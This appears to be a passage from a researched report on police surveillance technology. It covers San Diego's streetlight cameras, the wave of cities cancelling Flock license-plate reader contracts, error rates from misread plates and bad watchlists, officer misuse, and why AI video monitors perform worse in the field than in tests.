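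The city also kept the video, although traffic counts didn't require it. Portland, Oregon, used the same equipment for planning and stored no video. In November 2019 San Diego's City Attorney pointed out that the city could do the same by setting the storage time to zero. If San Diego had done this from the start, detectives would have found no footage of the killing on the streetlamp's camera.

The new use also cost the police little. The city had already paid for the cameras, and its first service package included a company that retrieved video for authorized police staff. To get video, a detective needed only a written request approved by a commanding officer. To buy 3,000 cameras of its own, the department would have had to find the money and defend the purchase in public.

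Finally, no rule required the police to get new approval. KPBS, the local public broadcaster, reported in 2019 that police use had not been part of the approved plan, and that two council members hadn't known about it. In London, TfL at least had to update a privacy assessment when it began using its station cameras to catch repeat fare evaders.

The port's trial shows that function creep isn't inevitable. The harbor police were interested in the sensors, but port staff decided to use them only for traffic and never turned on the gunshot-detection software. But that decision depended on the judgment of a few employees running a short trial, and it might not have lasted if the port had expanded to the 200 sensors it was considering.

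Once a system has a new use, that use can become the reason to keep it. By 2022, the budget analyst expected only the police to benefit if the city restored remote access to the footage.

### Why accuracy doesn't carry over to a new use

Suppose a sensor misses 50 of 1,000 passing cars and counts 50 shadows as cars. Its total is still 1,000, which is all a traffic engineer needs. But a detective who searches the same data for one of those cars has a 5% chance of finding no record of it, and may waste time on the shadows.

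A system that does poorly at its first purpose can still be useful for another. San Diego's streetlight sensors couldn't direct drivers to parking, but police used their video to follow a murder suspect for ten blocks until he took off his mask.

In October 2019, the city finished checking that each sensor worked and that its software detected what a person would see in the same view. This was a sensible test for counting, but a sensor could pass it and still be unable to show a recognizable face at night. In June 2020, only 2,005 of the 3,051 installed sensors were fully operational. A faulty sensor is a bigger problem for a detective, who needs the one camera that faced the crime, than for a planner, who can estimate traffic on a street from sensors nearby.

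The errors also have different consequences, since a wrong count might lead to a badly timed traffic light, while a wrong identification could lead to an innocent person's arrest. The success of streetlight video in homicide cases did not show how often a license-plate reader would misread a plate.

### The police case and the critics' case

The police can cite some strong individual examples of useful footage. In one, a driver ran a red light and killed a passenger in another car, then blamed the victim's husband, who was driving that car. The video showed that the husband was not at fault. The San Diego County Grand Jury's *Smart Streetlights* (2022) adds that footage from the Gaslamp district helped show that a homicide suspect had acted in self-defense. The cameras also recorded a sheriff's deputy fatally shooting a fleeing man, and the footage helped convict the deputy.

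The evidence on the program as a whole is weaker. According to the San Diego Police Department's *Cases Using Streetlight Footage*, detectives described the footage as critical or helpful in 185 of the 322 instances (57%). This is far higher than the share of useful alerts in Paris, but detectives requested video only when they already knew a crime had occurred. They also judged the footage themselves, and the figure doesn't show how many cases they would have solved without it.

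The city could have estimated how much the video helped police solve hit-and-runs by comparing cases near working sensors with cases near broken ones in similar areas. Police had no say in where the sensors went, and about a third of the sensors weren't fully working by June 2020. If police solved more of the cases near working sensors, that would be good evidence that the video helped.

At 20 requests a month, the estimated running cost is about $10,000 per request, or about $17,000 for each request that detectives found critical or helpful. That seems reasonable for a murder investigation but not for a vandalism case.

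Critics argue that the city put cameras over its streets without telling people. In These Times' *How San Diego Built a Surveillance Apparatus Under the Guise of "Sustainability"* reports that most residents learned about the filming from the media in 2019. The city's documents support this criticism. The 2018 fact sheet was misleading, and the police wrote their own rules after they had started using the video.

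The critics had less evidence that anyone had misused the first system. The grand jury said it had received no objective data showing any abuse of privacy. But it listed no privacy advocates among its interviewees, who included police, city officials and a council member, so it might not have heard of abuses.

### The shutdown and the surveillance ordinance

Protests grew in early 2020 while the city was running short of money. Mayor Kevin Faulconer first proposed about $2.1 million for the program in the next budget, but the proposal fell to about $825,000, paid from parking-meter fees, according to Voice of San Diego. In September he ordered the city to turn off the sensors until it had an ordinance on surveillance technology, Cities Today reports.

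The shutdown was only partial. The city stopped paying for remote access, but in 2022 police with a warrant could still take video directly from a unit within five days of the recording. According to the grand jury, taking the video this way left the camera unusable.

The council created a Privacy Advisory Board in April 2022 and adopted the surveillance ordinance on August 2. City departments had to write an impact report and a use policy for each surveillance technology and present it to the public. The council would also review each technology every year. The ordinance added the approval step that had been missing in 2018, but staff identified more than 300 existing technologies to review, and the city needed an extension to avoid pausing some that it used daily.

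In June 2022, the grand jury urged the city to restore police access immediately, citing rising crime. The budget analyst's proposed response rejected this because the 2021 crime rate was close to its 2018 level and about a quarter of its 1989 peak.

### The return with license-plate readers

The police then proposed a new system built for investigations. In June 2023 the privacy board recommended that the council reject it, citing unclear goals and measures of effectiveness, among other problems, according to OB Rag's *San Diego's Privacy Board Recommends City Reject SDPD Purchase of Smart Streetlights* (2023). The council approved it anyway on August 1, as Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023) reported, and gave final approval in November. The system would have 500 Ubicquia streetlight cameras with Flock Safety plate readers, a feature that the 2019 police rules had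 banned. Winkley put the cost at nearly $12 million over five years.

The City of San Diego credited the new system with contributing to 229 criminal cases and 166 arrests in 2024. In 2025 the system assisted in 361 investigations and helped identify suspects in nine homicides, according to police figures in Hoodline's *San Diego budget brawl pits Flock cameras against library hours* (2026). That is about $6,600 per investigation, less than the first system's estimated cost per request. But "assisted" could again mean anything from a decisive lead to a minor detail, and the counts don't measure how often the readers were wrong.

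In June 2026, some council members tried but failed to cut the plate readers from the budget to pay for libraries and parks. A council committee voted on October 21 to end use of the readers, as Bowen (2026) reported in *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock*.

On November 12, *San Diego Police used Flock to surveil officers, domestic violence victim* (McWhinney, 2026) revealed that investigators had also used the plate readers to track an officer suspected of having a sexual relationship with a domestic violence victim, and to track the victim. The department said it had used the readers in six internal investigations and that its policy allowed this, according to *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (NBC 7 San Diego, 2026). Two more council members then withdrew their support, creating a veto-proof majority against the readers.

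The dispute this time was over whether the police's use policy covered internal investigations. The council had approved both the technology and the policy, but that didn't prevent the dispute, so an approval rule also needs to define the permitted uses narrowly. Accuracy wasn't the issue, since better plate readers would have tracked the woman more closely. The ordinance did make it easier for the council to respond, and the council president moved the annual review up from December to November 16.

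The council voted 7–0 that day to end police use of the plate readers. It also voted 5–2 to withdraw approval for the streetlight cameras, because the contract doesn't allow the city to keep one system without the other, according to *San Diego shuts off all ALPR, Smart Streetlight cameras* (Balc, 2026). The council reauthorized dozens of other police surveillance technologies.

All officers except two administrators had lost access by noon the next day, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article republished by PANA, an immigrant and refugee group that campaigned against the cameras. Flock confirmed on November 20 that it had disconnected its service. Police will keep the data they had already saved as evidence, and the rest is due for deletion. Ubicquia is to remove the cameras at no cost to the city.

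San Diego is the largest American city to have shut off such a network, though others have canceled similar contracts. The city is still paying for its first streetlight sensors, which Voice of San Diego (2023) reported would cost about $1 million a year for another decade.

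## License-plate readers and the cities that dropped them

San Diego was one of hundreds of local governments that gave up plate readers in 2025 and 2026. The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that is suing two cities over such cameras, counted 284 cancellations between January 2025 and October 22, 2026. All the cancellations it lists for September and October involve Flock Safety, the Atlanta company that also supplied San Diego.

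License-plate readers make serious mistakes, even though reading a plate seems much easier than recognizing a gun or a fight. In Roseville, California, police found that 71% of the alerts they reviewed came from misread plates. But cities that dropped the readers rarely gave inaccuracy as their reason. They more often objected to who could search the records and for what purpose.

### What the cameras record and who can search it

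A Flock camera photographs the back of each passing vehicle, and software reads the plate. The City of San Diego (2025) explains that the system stores the plate number with the time, date and location, and sometimes the vehicle's make, model and color.

The software compares each plate with a "hot list" of wanted vehicles and alerts police to a match. Officers can also search past records to see where a car has been, or look for a type of car when they don't know the plate.

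According to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026), a search can include cameras in other communities that share their data, so the network's size is central to its value. A town with ten cameras can search thousands. But outside officers can also search the town's cameras, and they follow their own department's rules. Koebler (2026) reports in *How Cities Are Forced to Funnel License Plate Data* that some city data also reaches a federal database through an anti-drug program.

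Flock says more than 5,000 communities use its products. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts the number of law enforcement agencies at 7,000, and Breached.Company estimates there are about 120,000 cameras. Flock claims in its marketing that it records over 20 billion plate reads a month, which would be roughly 5,500 per camera per day if the camera estimate is right.

### Misread plates

Flock claims 99% accuracy, which would still mean 200 million mistakes a month, according to *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras* (Hughes, 2026). The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) cites another company figure, that the cameras accurately capture 93 of every 100 plates. The two may measure different things, since a camera can fail to capture a plate without misreading it. Gadget Review's *The $7.5 Billion Death Trap* says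 Flock doesn't publish specific error rates, and cites a 2021 test by the surveillance research firm IPVM in which the software got the state wrong about 10% of the time.

Most misreads do no harm, because the wrong number isn't on a hot list. But wanted cars are also rare, so most alerts can still be wrong. Suppose cameras read a million plates and misread 1% of them, and one in 1,000 of the misread numbers happens to be on the list. The police get 10 false alerts. If the cameras also correctly read four listed plates, 10 of the 14 alerts (71%) are misreads, even though 99% of the reads were right.

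Police in Roseville analyzed 1,427 Flock alerts from 2023 and 2024 and found that about 1,000 were misreads, according to records that Business Insider obtained and Carscoops (2026) describes. At most 29% of the alerts could have been right. These figures come from one city and may not describe Flock's current software.

License-plate readers also show why an average error rate can mislead. The software repeatedly flagged one innocent Roseville driver because it read a 9 on his plate as an 8. A driver whose plate the software misreads may face the same error at every camera in town.

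### Correct reads matched to wrong data

In Los Angeles, the known errors were in the list of stolen vehicles that police check plate reads against. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Los Angeles Police Department Automatic License Plate Reader System* covers August and September 2025, when the department's cameras made 210.5 million reads. 404 Media reports that officers acknowledged 161 alerts as accurate plate matches, then found that the cars weren't stolen. Alerts helped the police recover 337 stolen vehicles, according to the office of Los Angeles City Council District 13.

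Straight Arrow's *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* gives the cameras a 32.3% error rate, which is 161 / (161 + 337). The cameras had read all 161 plates correctly, and the rate excludes misreads and any alerts after which officers never found the car. The 161 errors amount to one in 1.3 million reads. The Met's error rates per face and per alert differ in a similar way.

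Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, blames the FBI's national database and its "archaic" structure, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Are Flock's AI-Powered License-Reading Cameras?*. That is a fair point, because Flock doesn't maintain the database. But police act on the alert, and reading a plate correctly doesn't help the driver if the database is wrong.

The Institute for Justice has collected 37 incidents since 2018, most of them wrongful stops or arrests. These four went wrong in different ways:

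| Error | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Misread plate | A camera in Toledo, Ohio, read a 7 as a 2 | Police set a dog on the driver and jailed him for several hours |
| Outdated list entry | Police in Hercules, California, had a recovered rental car on their list | Officers detained the driver and his brother at gunpoint |
| Wrong plate on the list | Officers in Cherry Hills, Colorado, entered an innocent driver's number | Police stopped him repeatedly |
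| Wrong conclusion from a record | Officers in Volusia County, Florida, mistook a car for one at a fatal accident | The driver spent 13 days in jail |

Better reading software would have prevented only the Toledo error. The Institute attributed about a third of the first 27 incidents to machine error and the rest to human error. In nearly two-thirds of the 27, officers pointed guns at innocent people. That share probably overstates how often this happens after a false alert, because the Institute relied on news reports and court records, and short, polite stops rarely make the news.

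### Two errors in Plymouth, Minnesota

One well-documented stop would not have happened without both a bad list entry and a misread plate. On June 28, 2026, police in Plymouth used four cars to box in Joel Feder, an automotive journalist, and his wife in a store parking lot. Feder was testing a Range Rover with the New Jersey plate 34 10 DTM, on which the 10 is much smaller than the other characters.

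Feder (2026), in *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over ‘Stolen’ Plates*, traces the stop to a different plate, 34 03 DTM, which went missing during a photo shoot in Los Angeles. The police report left out the small digits, so the list contained "34 DTM." Flock's software also left out the small digits on Feder's plate, so the two matched. If either the list or the software had included them, there would have been no alert. An officer told Feder that the cameras were tracking four other cars with similar plates around Minnesota that week.

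Hughes reports that Flock thought the system had worked correctly. It did match the characters it had read to the list. But the photo on an officer's phone clearly showed the missing 10, and police had followed the car for days, so they had plenty of time to compare the photo with the list entry.

### Counting the cancellations

Local governments canceled 82 Flock contracts between 2021 and the end of May 2026, according to Common Dreams. TechSpot reports that Secure Justice, a campaign group in Oakland, put the total at 214 cities and counties by late August. Ninety left in August, four times as many as in July.

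Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* uses a community-maintained spreadsheet of terminations, suspensions and nonrenewals. Its dates are approximate and usually refer to a vote, an announcement or a news report, not the day the cameras were switched off. The Institute for Justice's later count of 284 excludes places that only paused their cameras or changed suppliers, but includes contracts with companies other than Flock. It counts the city of Newburgh, New York, twice, so the total may be slightly too high. Because the methods differ, the rise from 214 to 284 doesn't measure how many cities left in September and October.

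Flock says new city partnerships in 2026 have outnumbered nonrenewals by about 10 to one. Secure Justice had counted 165 cancellations that year by late August, so at that ratio Flock would have gained about 1,650 customers in eight months, a third of all the communities it serves. Flock may not be counting early terminations, which make up about two-thirds of the Institute's entries for September and October. Still, 284 departures would be about 6% of 5,000 communities.

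### What the search logs revealed

In Pflugerville, Texas, a resident named Sam Aly requested records of who had searched the city's cameras. Petrovich (2026) reports in *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface* that the records showed 1.6 million searches by outside agencies. The city manager had staff cover the lenses, and on August 25, 2026, the council voted unanimously to end the contract. The number doesn't show that any search was improper, since one search can cover thousands of cameras across the network. But city officials hadn't told residents how widely outsiders could search.

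Immigration enforcement made this sharing more controversial. *My City Just Banned Flock After I Was Wrongfully Stopped* (Feder, 2026) reports that Plymouth had shared data with about 36 other departments but stopped after immigration-related searches in counties farther north. Michigan Public (2026) reports that speakers at a council meeting in Flagstaff, Arizona, also raised a search by Texas deputies for a woman who had an abortion. The mayor had hoped to keep the cameras under stricter rules but concluded that residents no longer trusted Flock.

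Cambridge, Massachusetts, removed its 16 cameras in October 2025, partly because of concerns about federal law enforcement. In late November, Flock's technicians followed an old work order and installed two more without the city's knowledge. Cambridge called this a material breach of trust and terminated the contract (City of Cambridge, 2025).

Officers' misuse of the data was another common reason cities dropped the readers. The Philadelphia Inquirer cites a Washington Post report that at least 50 officers had been accused of, charged with or convicted of misusing plate readers, including to stalk girlfriends and ex-wives. Chesterton, Indiana, dropped its cameras after appointing a special prosecutor to investigate a former police corporal.

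Not every audit found abuse. One in Pasadena, California, linked the police department's searches to legitimate investigations and found no unauthorized access, according to Pasadena Now (2026). However, auditors can detect misuse from a search log only if officers entered their true reasons. *‘I don’t remember the case number leave me alone'* (Collins, 2026), whose headline quotes one such entry, reports that some officers elsewhere entered bogus reasons. To check the reasons, an auditor would need to compare a sample of searches with the case files.

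### Whether cities left because of errors

Cities have mostly dropped plate readers for reasons other than inaccuracy. The Institute for Justice gives a short explanation for each of its roughly 90 entries for September and October 2026. It mentions privacy, public trust, misuse or residents' objections in more than half of them, cost or lost state funding in about one in ten, and misread plates in none. Cumberland, Rhode Island, dropped its readers after a lawsuit over a false arrest, but in that case officers had used a Flock photo to identify a driver and arrested the wrong person.

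Some cities left for reasons that had even less to do with accuracy. *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock* (Gioino, 2026) reports that several canceled early in 2026 after a Super Bowl ad for Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, although Flock wasn't in the ad. Panama City and Live Oak, Florida, left after the state barred the cameras from its rights of way. Each departure also gives the remaining members less reason to stay. Richmond, Virginia, said its readers had become "less useful" because neighboring governments had left the network.

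Breached.Company disagrees and lists false stolen-vehicle alerts among the main causes, citing Los Angeles. But Los Angeles is a doubtful example. The council office says that four days after the news that the city's police were leaving Flock, a police commission meeting revealed that they were negotiating a new contract.

The oversight board in Oak Park, Illinois, published regular reports on the village's Flock license-plate readers. In a typical report, a third or more of the stops prompted by Flock alerts ended with police releasing the driver because of data problems. The board also found no evidence that the cameras had played a meaningful role in any criminal investigation, and the village ended the contract in August 2025.

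Oak Park was the only place the Institute found that regularly published such errors. Before Chicago dropped its gunshot sensors, its council had a count of how few alerts led to evidence of a crime. Most cities with plate readers had no comparable figure to cite as a reason to leave. Wrongful stops also damage trust, even when officials later talk about privacy. Plymouth's police chief had a slide about Feder's stop ready for a study session on Flock, held just before the meeting where the council voted 6–1 to cancel.

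Some cities have also rejected Flock's competitors, which suggests that error rates were not the main objection to Flock. Aleksey (2026) reports in *Flock is out* that Englewood, Colorado, rejected cameras from Axon, another police technology company, when it left Flock, and that Albany, California, turned down Motorola's over privacy and immigration concerns. Denver, however, dropped Flock and chose Axon in March 2026. Privacy experts say the rivals are no better, according to Diaz (2026) in *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*.

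### The case for keeping the cameras

The 337 vehicles recovered in Los Angeles are good evidence that plate readers help find stolen cars, though police would have found some of them anyway. *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras* (Stieber, 2026) reports that Tempe, Arizona, credited its cameras with helping police even as it ended the contract. Plymouth's mayor, who cast the only vote to keep Flock, said he was weighing residents' safety against "basically the bad PR that Flock has."

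Other officials, in Hays County and San Marcos, Texas, rejected the cameras after asking for evidence that they worked and not getting it, as Hamid (2025) recounts in *Procurement Power* for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Hundreds of cities have switched off their cameras at different times, so researchers could compare how often police recover stolen cars in those cities and in similar cities that kept the cameras.

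Even useful alerts can overwhelm the police. Oakland's cameras produced 1.09 million hot-list alerts in 2025, according to Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts*. That is about one every 29 seconds, almost the same rate as at the Cannes film festival. Officers kept some stolen-vehicle alerts off because they couldn't respond to them.

Flock announced changes on August 13, 2026. Officers must now enter a case number for every search. Software also checks all searches for abnormal activity, a feature that only about a third of agencies had been using. The company cut the default storage time from 30 days to seven and gave departments more control over sharing. For example, a city could let another city search for stolen cars but block immigration searches.

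These changes address misuse more than wrongful stops, since none corrects a misread plate or removes an old list entry. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, notes that officers have easily evaded earlier requirements to give a reason. Agencies can still choose to keep data longer than seven days. EFF (2026) also argues that nothing prevents Flock from reversing the changes if police start moving to its competitors.

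### A federal ruling on searches without a warrant

A court may limit such searches more firmly than company policy can. Judge Sara Hill found that a deputy in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, followed a Mazda in May 2026 for no apparent reason other than its California plate. He searched Flock's records of the car without a warrant and stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle, ostensibly for changing lanes without signaling. On October 1, Hill ruled that the Flock search had violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. She threw out the Flock evidence and everything the deputy had found in the car, according to Bot Mutiny's *Federal Judge Rules a Deputy's Warrantless Flock Search Was Unconstitutional* (2026).

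Hill relied heavily on *Chatrie*, a June 2026 Supreme Court decision that the Fourth Amendment limits police searches of historical cell phone locations. Hill's ruling doesn't bind other courts, which until then had consistently allowed plate-reader searches without a warrant because the cameras don't follow a person minute by minute (Smalley, 2026, *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence*). One court had upheld the system in Norfolk, Virginia, and residents said in January that they would appeal.

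Hill objected to the search of Kyle's past movements, and more accurate cameras wouldn't have addressed that objection. The same was true in San Diego's dispute over internal investigations.

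## Why test results and field results differ

The same monitor can perform very differently in two places. NEC's face recognition software was right in 99.4% of its alerts for the Met in early 2026, but wrong in the only alert it raised for the British Transport Police. The table compares the main deployments. A blank cell means that no figure or test is known.

| System and task | Test before use | Alerts | Correct | Useful to staff | Misses measured? | Outcome |
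|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willesden Green, behavior (2022–23) | Staff acted out events at the station | over 44,000 | | | Some recordings checked, no figure published | Ended; narrower trials followed |
| RATP, intrusions, objects and crowds (2024 Olympics) | Laboratory footage, then 10 days of tuning | 2,085 | 1,569 | 14 | No | Trial extended to 2030 |
| Cannes film festival, behavior and weapons (2024) | Laboratory footage, then 4 days of setup | 37,194 | | 0 of 25,639 processed | No | Used again with higher thresholds |
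| Met, faces (January–June 2026) | Volunteers in street crowds | 1,674 | up to 1,664 | about 60% | In the volunteer test only | In use and growing |
| British Transport Police, faces (February–July 2026) | Same street test | 1 | 0 | 0 | No | Extended to November |
| Baltimore County schools, guns (2023–25) | | thousands | | under 1% required notifying police | No | Students suing; contract ends in 2027 |
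| Queensland, phones and seat belts (2024) | Three months of warning letters | 2.7 million | about 114,000 | about 114,000 fines | Weekly checks, no figure published | In use |
| New York police, gunfire (June 2023) | | 940 | 122 to 893 | | Confirmed shootings only | Renewed |
| Chicago police, gunfire (2020–21) | | 50,176 | | 4,556 with evidence of a gun crime | No | Ended; city seeking a replacement |
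| Roseville police, license plates (2023–24) | | 1,427 | at most about 430 | | No | |
| San Diego streetlights, traffic, then police video (2018–20) | Each sensor compared with a person's view | none (322 police requests) | | 185 requests | No | Shut off in 2020 |

The rows in the table can't be ranked, because each user defined "correct" and "useful" differently. An alert counts as correct in Paris if it matches the system's settings, in London if it names the right person, and in Queensland if reviewers uphold it. Definitions of "useful" vary even more. The RATP counted alerts that operators passed to its security control room, while Chicago's figure is based on evidence of a gun crime.

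Comparing figures within a row is safer than comparing across rows. At the RATP, for instance, most alerts were correct but almost none were useful. The face recognition software is the only one of these systems with a published recall figure from realistic conditions.

### Rare events

The events a monitor looks for are far more common in test sets than in a city. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports a weapon detector with 94.3% precision and 90.2% recall on 2,191 test images. All but 444 of those images (about 80%) contain a weapon, while a school camera may run for years without filming a gun.

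The effect is easy to calculate if the precision formula is rearranged, with r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and p for the base rate:

true alerts per false alert = (r / f) × (p / (1 − p))

The ratio r/f describes the monitor and p/(1 − p) describes the place. If each image counts once and every false detection was on a weapon-free image, the published figures imply a false-positive rate of about 21%. That is probably too high, since some false detections may have been on images with weapons, but any fixed rate shows the same pattern:

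| Share of images with a weapon | Recall | False-positive rate | True alerts per false alert | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (the test set) | 90% | 21% | 16.5 | 94% |
| 10% | 90% | 21% | 0.47 | 32% |
| 1% | 90% | 21% | 0.042 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 21% | 0.0004 | 0.04% |

The complete system also applies a stricter filter and looks for the weapon in several frames, which should remove many false alerts. But if one image in 10,000 showed a weapon, then even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, only 8% of the flagged images would contain one.

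Base rates are also the most likely reason the same face recognition software found hundreds of people for the Met but nobody for the British Transport Police, whose watchlist was very narrow.

### Cameras, weather and crowds

The SNCF's records roughly indicate how much performance depends on the site. During 23 days of setup before the Olympics, 437 of its 662 alerts (66%) were false, according to the Comité d'évaluation. Over the 56 days of operation, 42% to 44% were false. The law didn't allow suppliers to train the software on the stations' footage, so better zones and settings probably explain much of the improvement, although the mix of alerts may also have changed.

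Some sites got less preparation. The Paris police normally spend about a year finding the best position for a permanent camera, getting permits and installing it, but they put up the temporary Olympic cameras in a few days. In Cannes, poor coordination with the organizers of the NRJ Music Awards left some detection zones in unsuitable places. Dense crowds also hid people standing inside a detection zone, and no setting could correct that.

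### Correct alerts that staff don't need

A monitor can detect exactly what its rule describes and still be useless if the rule leaves out what matters to staff. According to TfL, one design principle at Willesden Green was that the software could tell staff from customers. Yet the unauthorized-access alert reported train drivers checking their trains, which fit the alert's rule but wasted the supervisor's time.

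Benchmarks can also err in the other direction and penalize alerts that an operator might want. *VESSI* (2026) asked vision-language models whether 50 normal videos showed any of 13 crimes, using a separate question for each crime and three wordings of each question, for a total of 1,950 questions per model. It counted every "yes" as a false alert, although some of the flagged frames may have shown unusual behavior worth checking. The model failures listed in *Structured Evidence Selection for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* include behavior that led up to an anomaly but fell outside the labeled period, even though an alert just before a fight would be more useful to a guard than one during it.

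### High thresholds and uncounted misses

Rare events and unfamiliar cameras make field results look worse than test results. High thresholds and uncounted misses can make them look better.

Suppose a monitor catches 90 of 100 real events and raises 900 false alerts. Its operators complain, so the supplier raises the alert threshold, and the monitor now catches 30 events and raises 10 false alerts. Precision has risen from 9% to 75% and the operators have stopped complaining, but the monitor misses 60 more events than before. If nobody counts misses, the city's figures will show only improvement.

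Something like this may have happened in Cannes. Officers were much happier after the city raised the alert thresholds, but the city didn't measure recall before or after the change.

### Alerts that staff ignore or misread

A test of the software alone doesn't include the staff who have to respond to its alerts. At Willesden Green, supervisors acknowledged 63% of the 720 alerts for crime and antisocial behavior but only 36% of the safeguarding alerts, which included the triggers based on past suicide attempts. About nine in ten of the crime and antisocial behavior alerts came from the bike and scooter detectors that TfL later switched off because of false alerts. So staff attention didn't go mainly to the most serious alerts, though supervisors could also act on an alert without acknowledging it.

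At Kenwood High School, staff responded to the gun detector's alert, but the principal missed the text saying it had been canceled. Testing the message on a phone would explain her error more accurately than testing the detector on more images.

### New uses

San Diego tested its streetlight sensors for counting, so the police learned little about whether the video would show a recognizable face at night. The use of license-plate readers has also changed. Chatellier (2026) recounts in *Flock, l’entreprise de surveillance au cœur des controverses aux Etats-Unis* that Flock's founder started the company after repeated car break-ins near his home, when police told him they couldn't help without plate numbers. Officers have since used the network for immigration searches and to look for a woman who had an abortion. A test on stolen cars can show how often the software reads a plate correctly,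 but not whether those later searches were acceptable.

### Whether newer models close the gap

Much of this evidence comes from software that cities chose between 2018 and 2024, and models have improved a lot since then. In the Met's early face recognition trials, for example, about one passer-by in 1,000 triggered a false alert. In 2026, the rate was about one in 300,000, even though the watchlists had become several times longer.

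Anomaly detection has made similar progress. *SEEK-VAU* (2026) lets a vision-language model search a video for evidence using at most 18 frames. Without training on either test set, it scored 87.7% AUC on UCF-Crime and 85.4% average precision on XD-Violence. A version that used a fixed selection of frames scored 70.4% and 65.1%, so much of the result comes from better searching. *RefineVAD* (2025) also transferred fairly well, losing 11 points when its training videos came from UCF-Crime instead of XD-Violence.

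Other transfers went much worse:

| Model | Learned from | Tested on | Result | Result when trained on the test's own data set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SEEK-VAU* | Neither test set | UCF-Crime | 87.7% AUC | |
| *SEEK-VAU* | Neither test set | XD-Violence | 85.4% average precision | |
| *RefineVAD* | UCF-Crime | XD-Violence | 77.6% average precision | 88.7% average precision |
| *Structured Evidence Selection for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* | ShanghaiTech | UCF-Crime | 56.1% AUC | |
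| *Structured Evidence Selection for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* | UCF-Crime | ShanghaiTech | 55.9% AUC | |
| Rashidi's simple detectors | One of four data sets | The other three | 49.9% AUC | 70.4% AUC |

The two results of about 56% were the best among the methods compared, but guessing would score 50%. Part of the explanation may be that UCF-Crime and XD-Violence both contain crimes and violence, while the anomalies in ShanghaiTech include cycling on a walkway, which a model trained to detect robberies would not have learned to flag.

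Rashidi's detectors show how many false alarms an operator could face when transfer fails. At a threshold that caught 90% of anomalous frames, they wrongly flagged a median of about 32,000 frames an hour on unfamiliar data sets. At ten frames a second, flagging 90% of normal frames at random would give almost the same number. DINOv2, the image model with the best average score on familiar data, lost the most on unfamiliar data. This is weak evidence that stronger models transfer worse, because all four models ended up near chance and DINOv2 had started highest. The detectors were also much simpler than a current vision-language model.

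Ordinary object detectors can also lose accuracy on new data. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) tested a standard detector on every pairing of its data sets. The detector lost the most accuracy when it moved from varied images to a narrow, specific setting, even after the researchers allowed for differences in labels. A city makes the same kind of move when it installs a general-purpose detector at one station.

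### Vision-language models and missed events

Vision-language models may avoid some false alerts by missing most events. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) cut the test videos of ShanghaiTech and CHAD, another surveillance data set, into clips of one to three seconds. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite whether each clip contained anything anomalous, using prompts of different lengths, then repeated the test with the data set's anomaly types listed in each prompt.

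The list made a huge difference. These are the results for the prompt with the highest score on ShanghaiTech, using three-second clips:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of an anomaly | 100% | 4.5% | 0.09 |
| Same prompt with the anomaly types listed | 81% | 53% | 0.64 |

F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either one is low. The best prompt without a list reached an F1 of only 0.29, and longer prompts didn't reliably help. On CHAD, which has sharper video, the best F1 was 0.48 even with the list, so better cameras alone may not solve the problem.

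The model could evidently detect many of the events but didn't report them until it was told what to look for. This helps a city that wants to detect fights or falls, since an operator can name them. It helps less with events that nobody thought to name. *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the same tendency as a "normality bias," in which models often fail to recognize crime and describe unusual scenes in milder terms. Such a model could seem excellent to control room operators because it would rarely send them alerts.

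Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is a small model, and stronger ones may behave differently. *PaSBench-Video* (2026) tests whether 13 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, warn of danger as a video plays. In one set of results, under the strictest scoring, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave at least one warning that was a hit in 94% of cases, but its first warning was a hit in only 48%. GPT-5.4 scored 18% on both measures. A model that keeps warning will often be right eventually, but by then staff may be ignoring its warnings. The benchmark therefore also counts warnings on 259 videos that contain no risk.

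Monitors can also adapt to each site after installation. *YUTELA* (2026) ran anomaly detection at four real sites for 170 hours, with model updates for individual cameras. Its experiments measured processing capacity, reliability and how long alerts took to arrive. They show that such a system can run for a week, but not whether the updates made its alerts more accurate.

The objection is partly right, because newer models make far fewer errors in face recognition and recognize crimes in unfamiliar videos much better than older ones. The evidence of improvement is much weaker for street cameras, where what counts as an anomaly depends on the place. These studies also don't report how many useful alerts a current model would raise on a camera during an ordinary week.

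### What a better model can and can't fix

A better model can remove many recognition errors, such as mistaking a puddle for a bag. It can also make up for the rarity of an event, but only if it improves greatly. If one image in 10,000 shows a weapon, the detector in the earlier calculation would need a false-positive rate of about 0.009% for half its alerts to be correct. That is about 2,400 times lower than the rate used in that calculation. Face recognition has improved by a few hundred times, so an improvement this large may be possible for a narrow task.

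Better models can also reduce alerts that staff don't need, if someone specifies which those are. A simple zone rule can't distinguish a cleaner from a trespasser, but a vision-language model might follow an instruction to ignore people in cleaning uniforms. It would still get some cases wrong, because a uniform doesn't prove that its wearer has permission to be there. No model can find a gun that is hidden from every camera, or tell whether someone is sleeping in a parked car if the image shows no sign of it.

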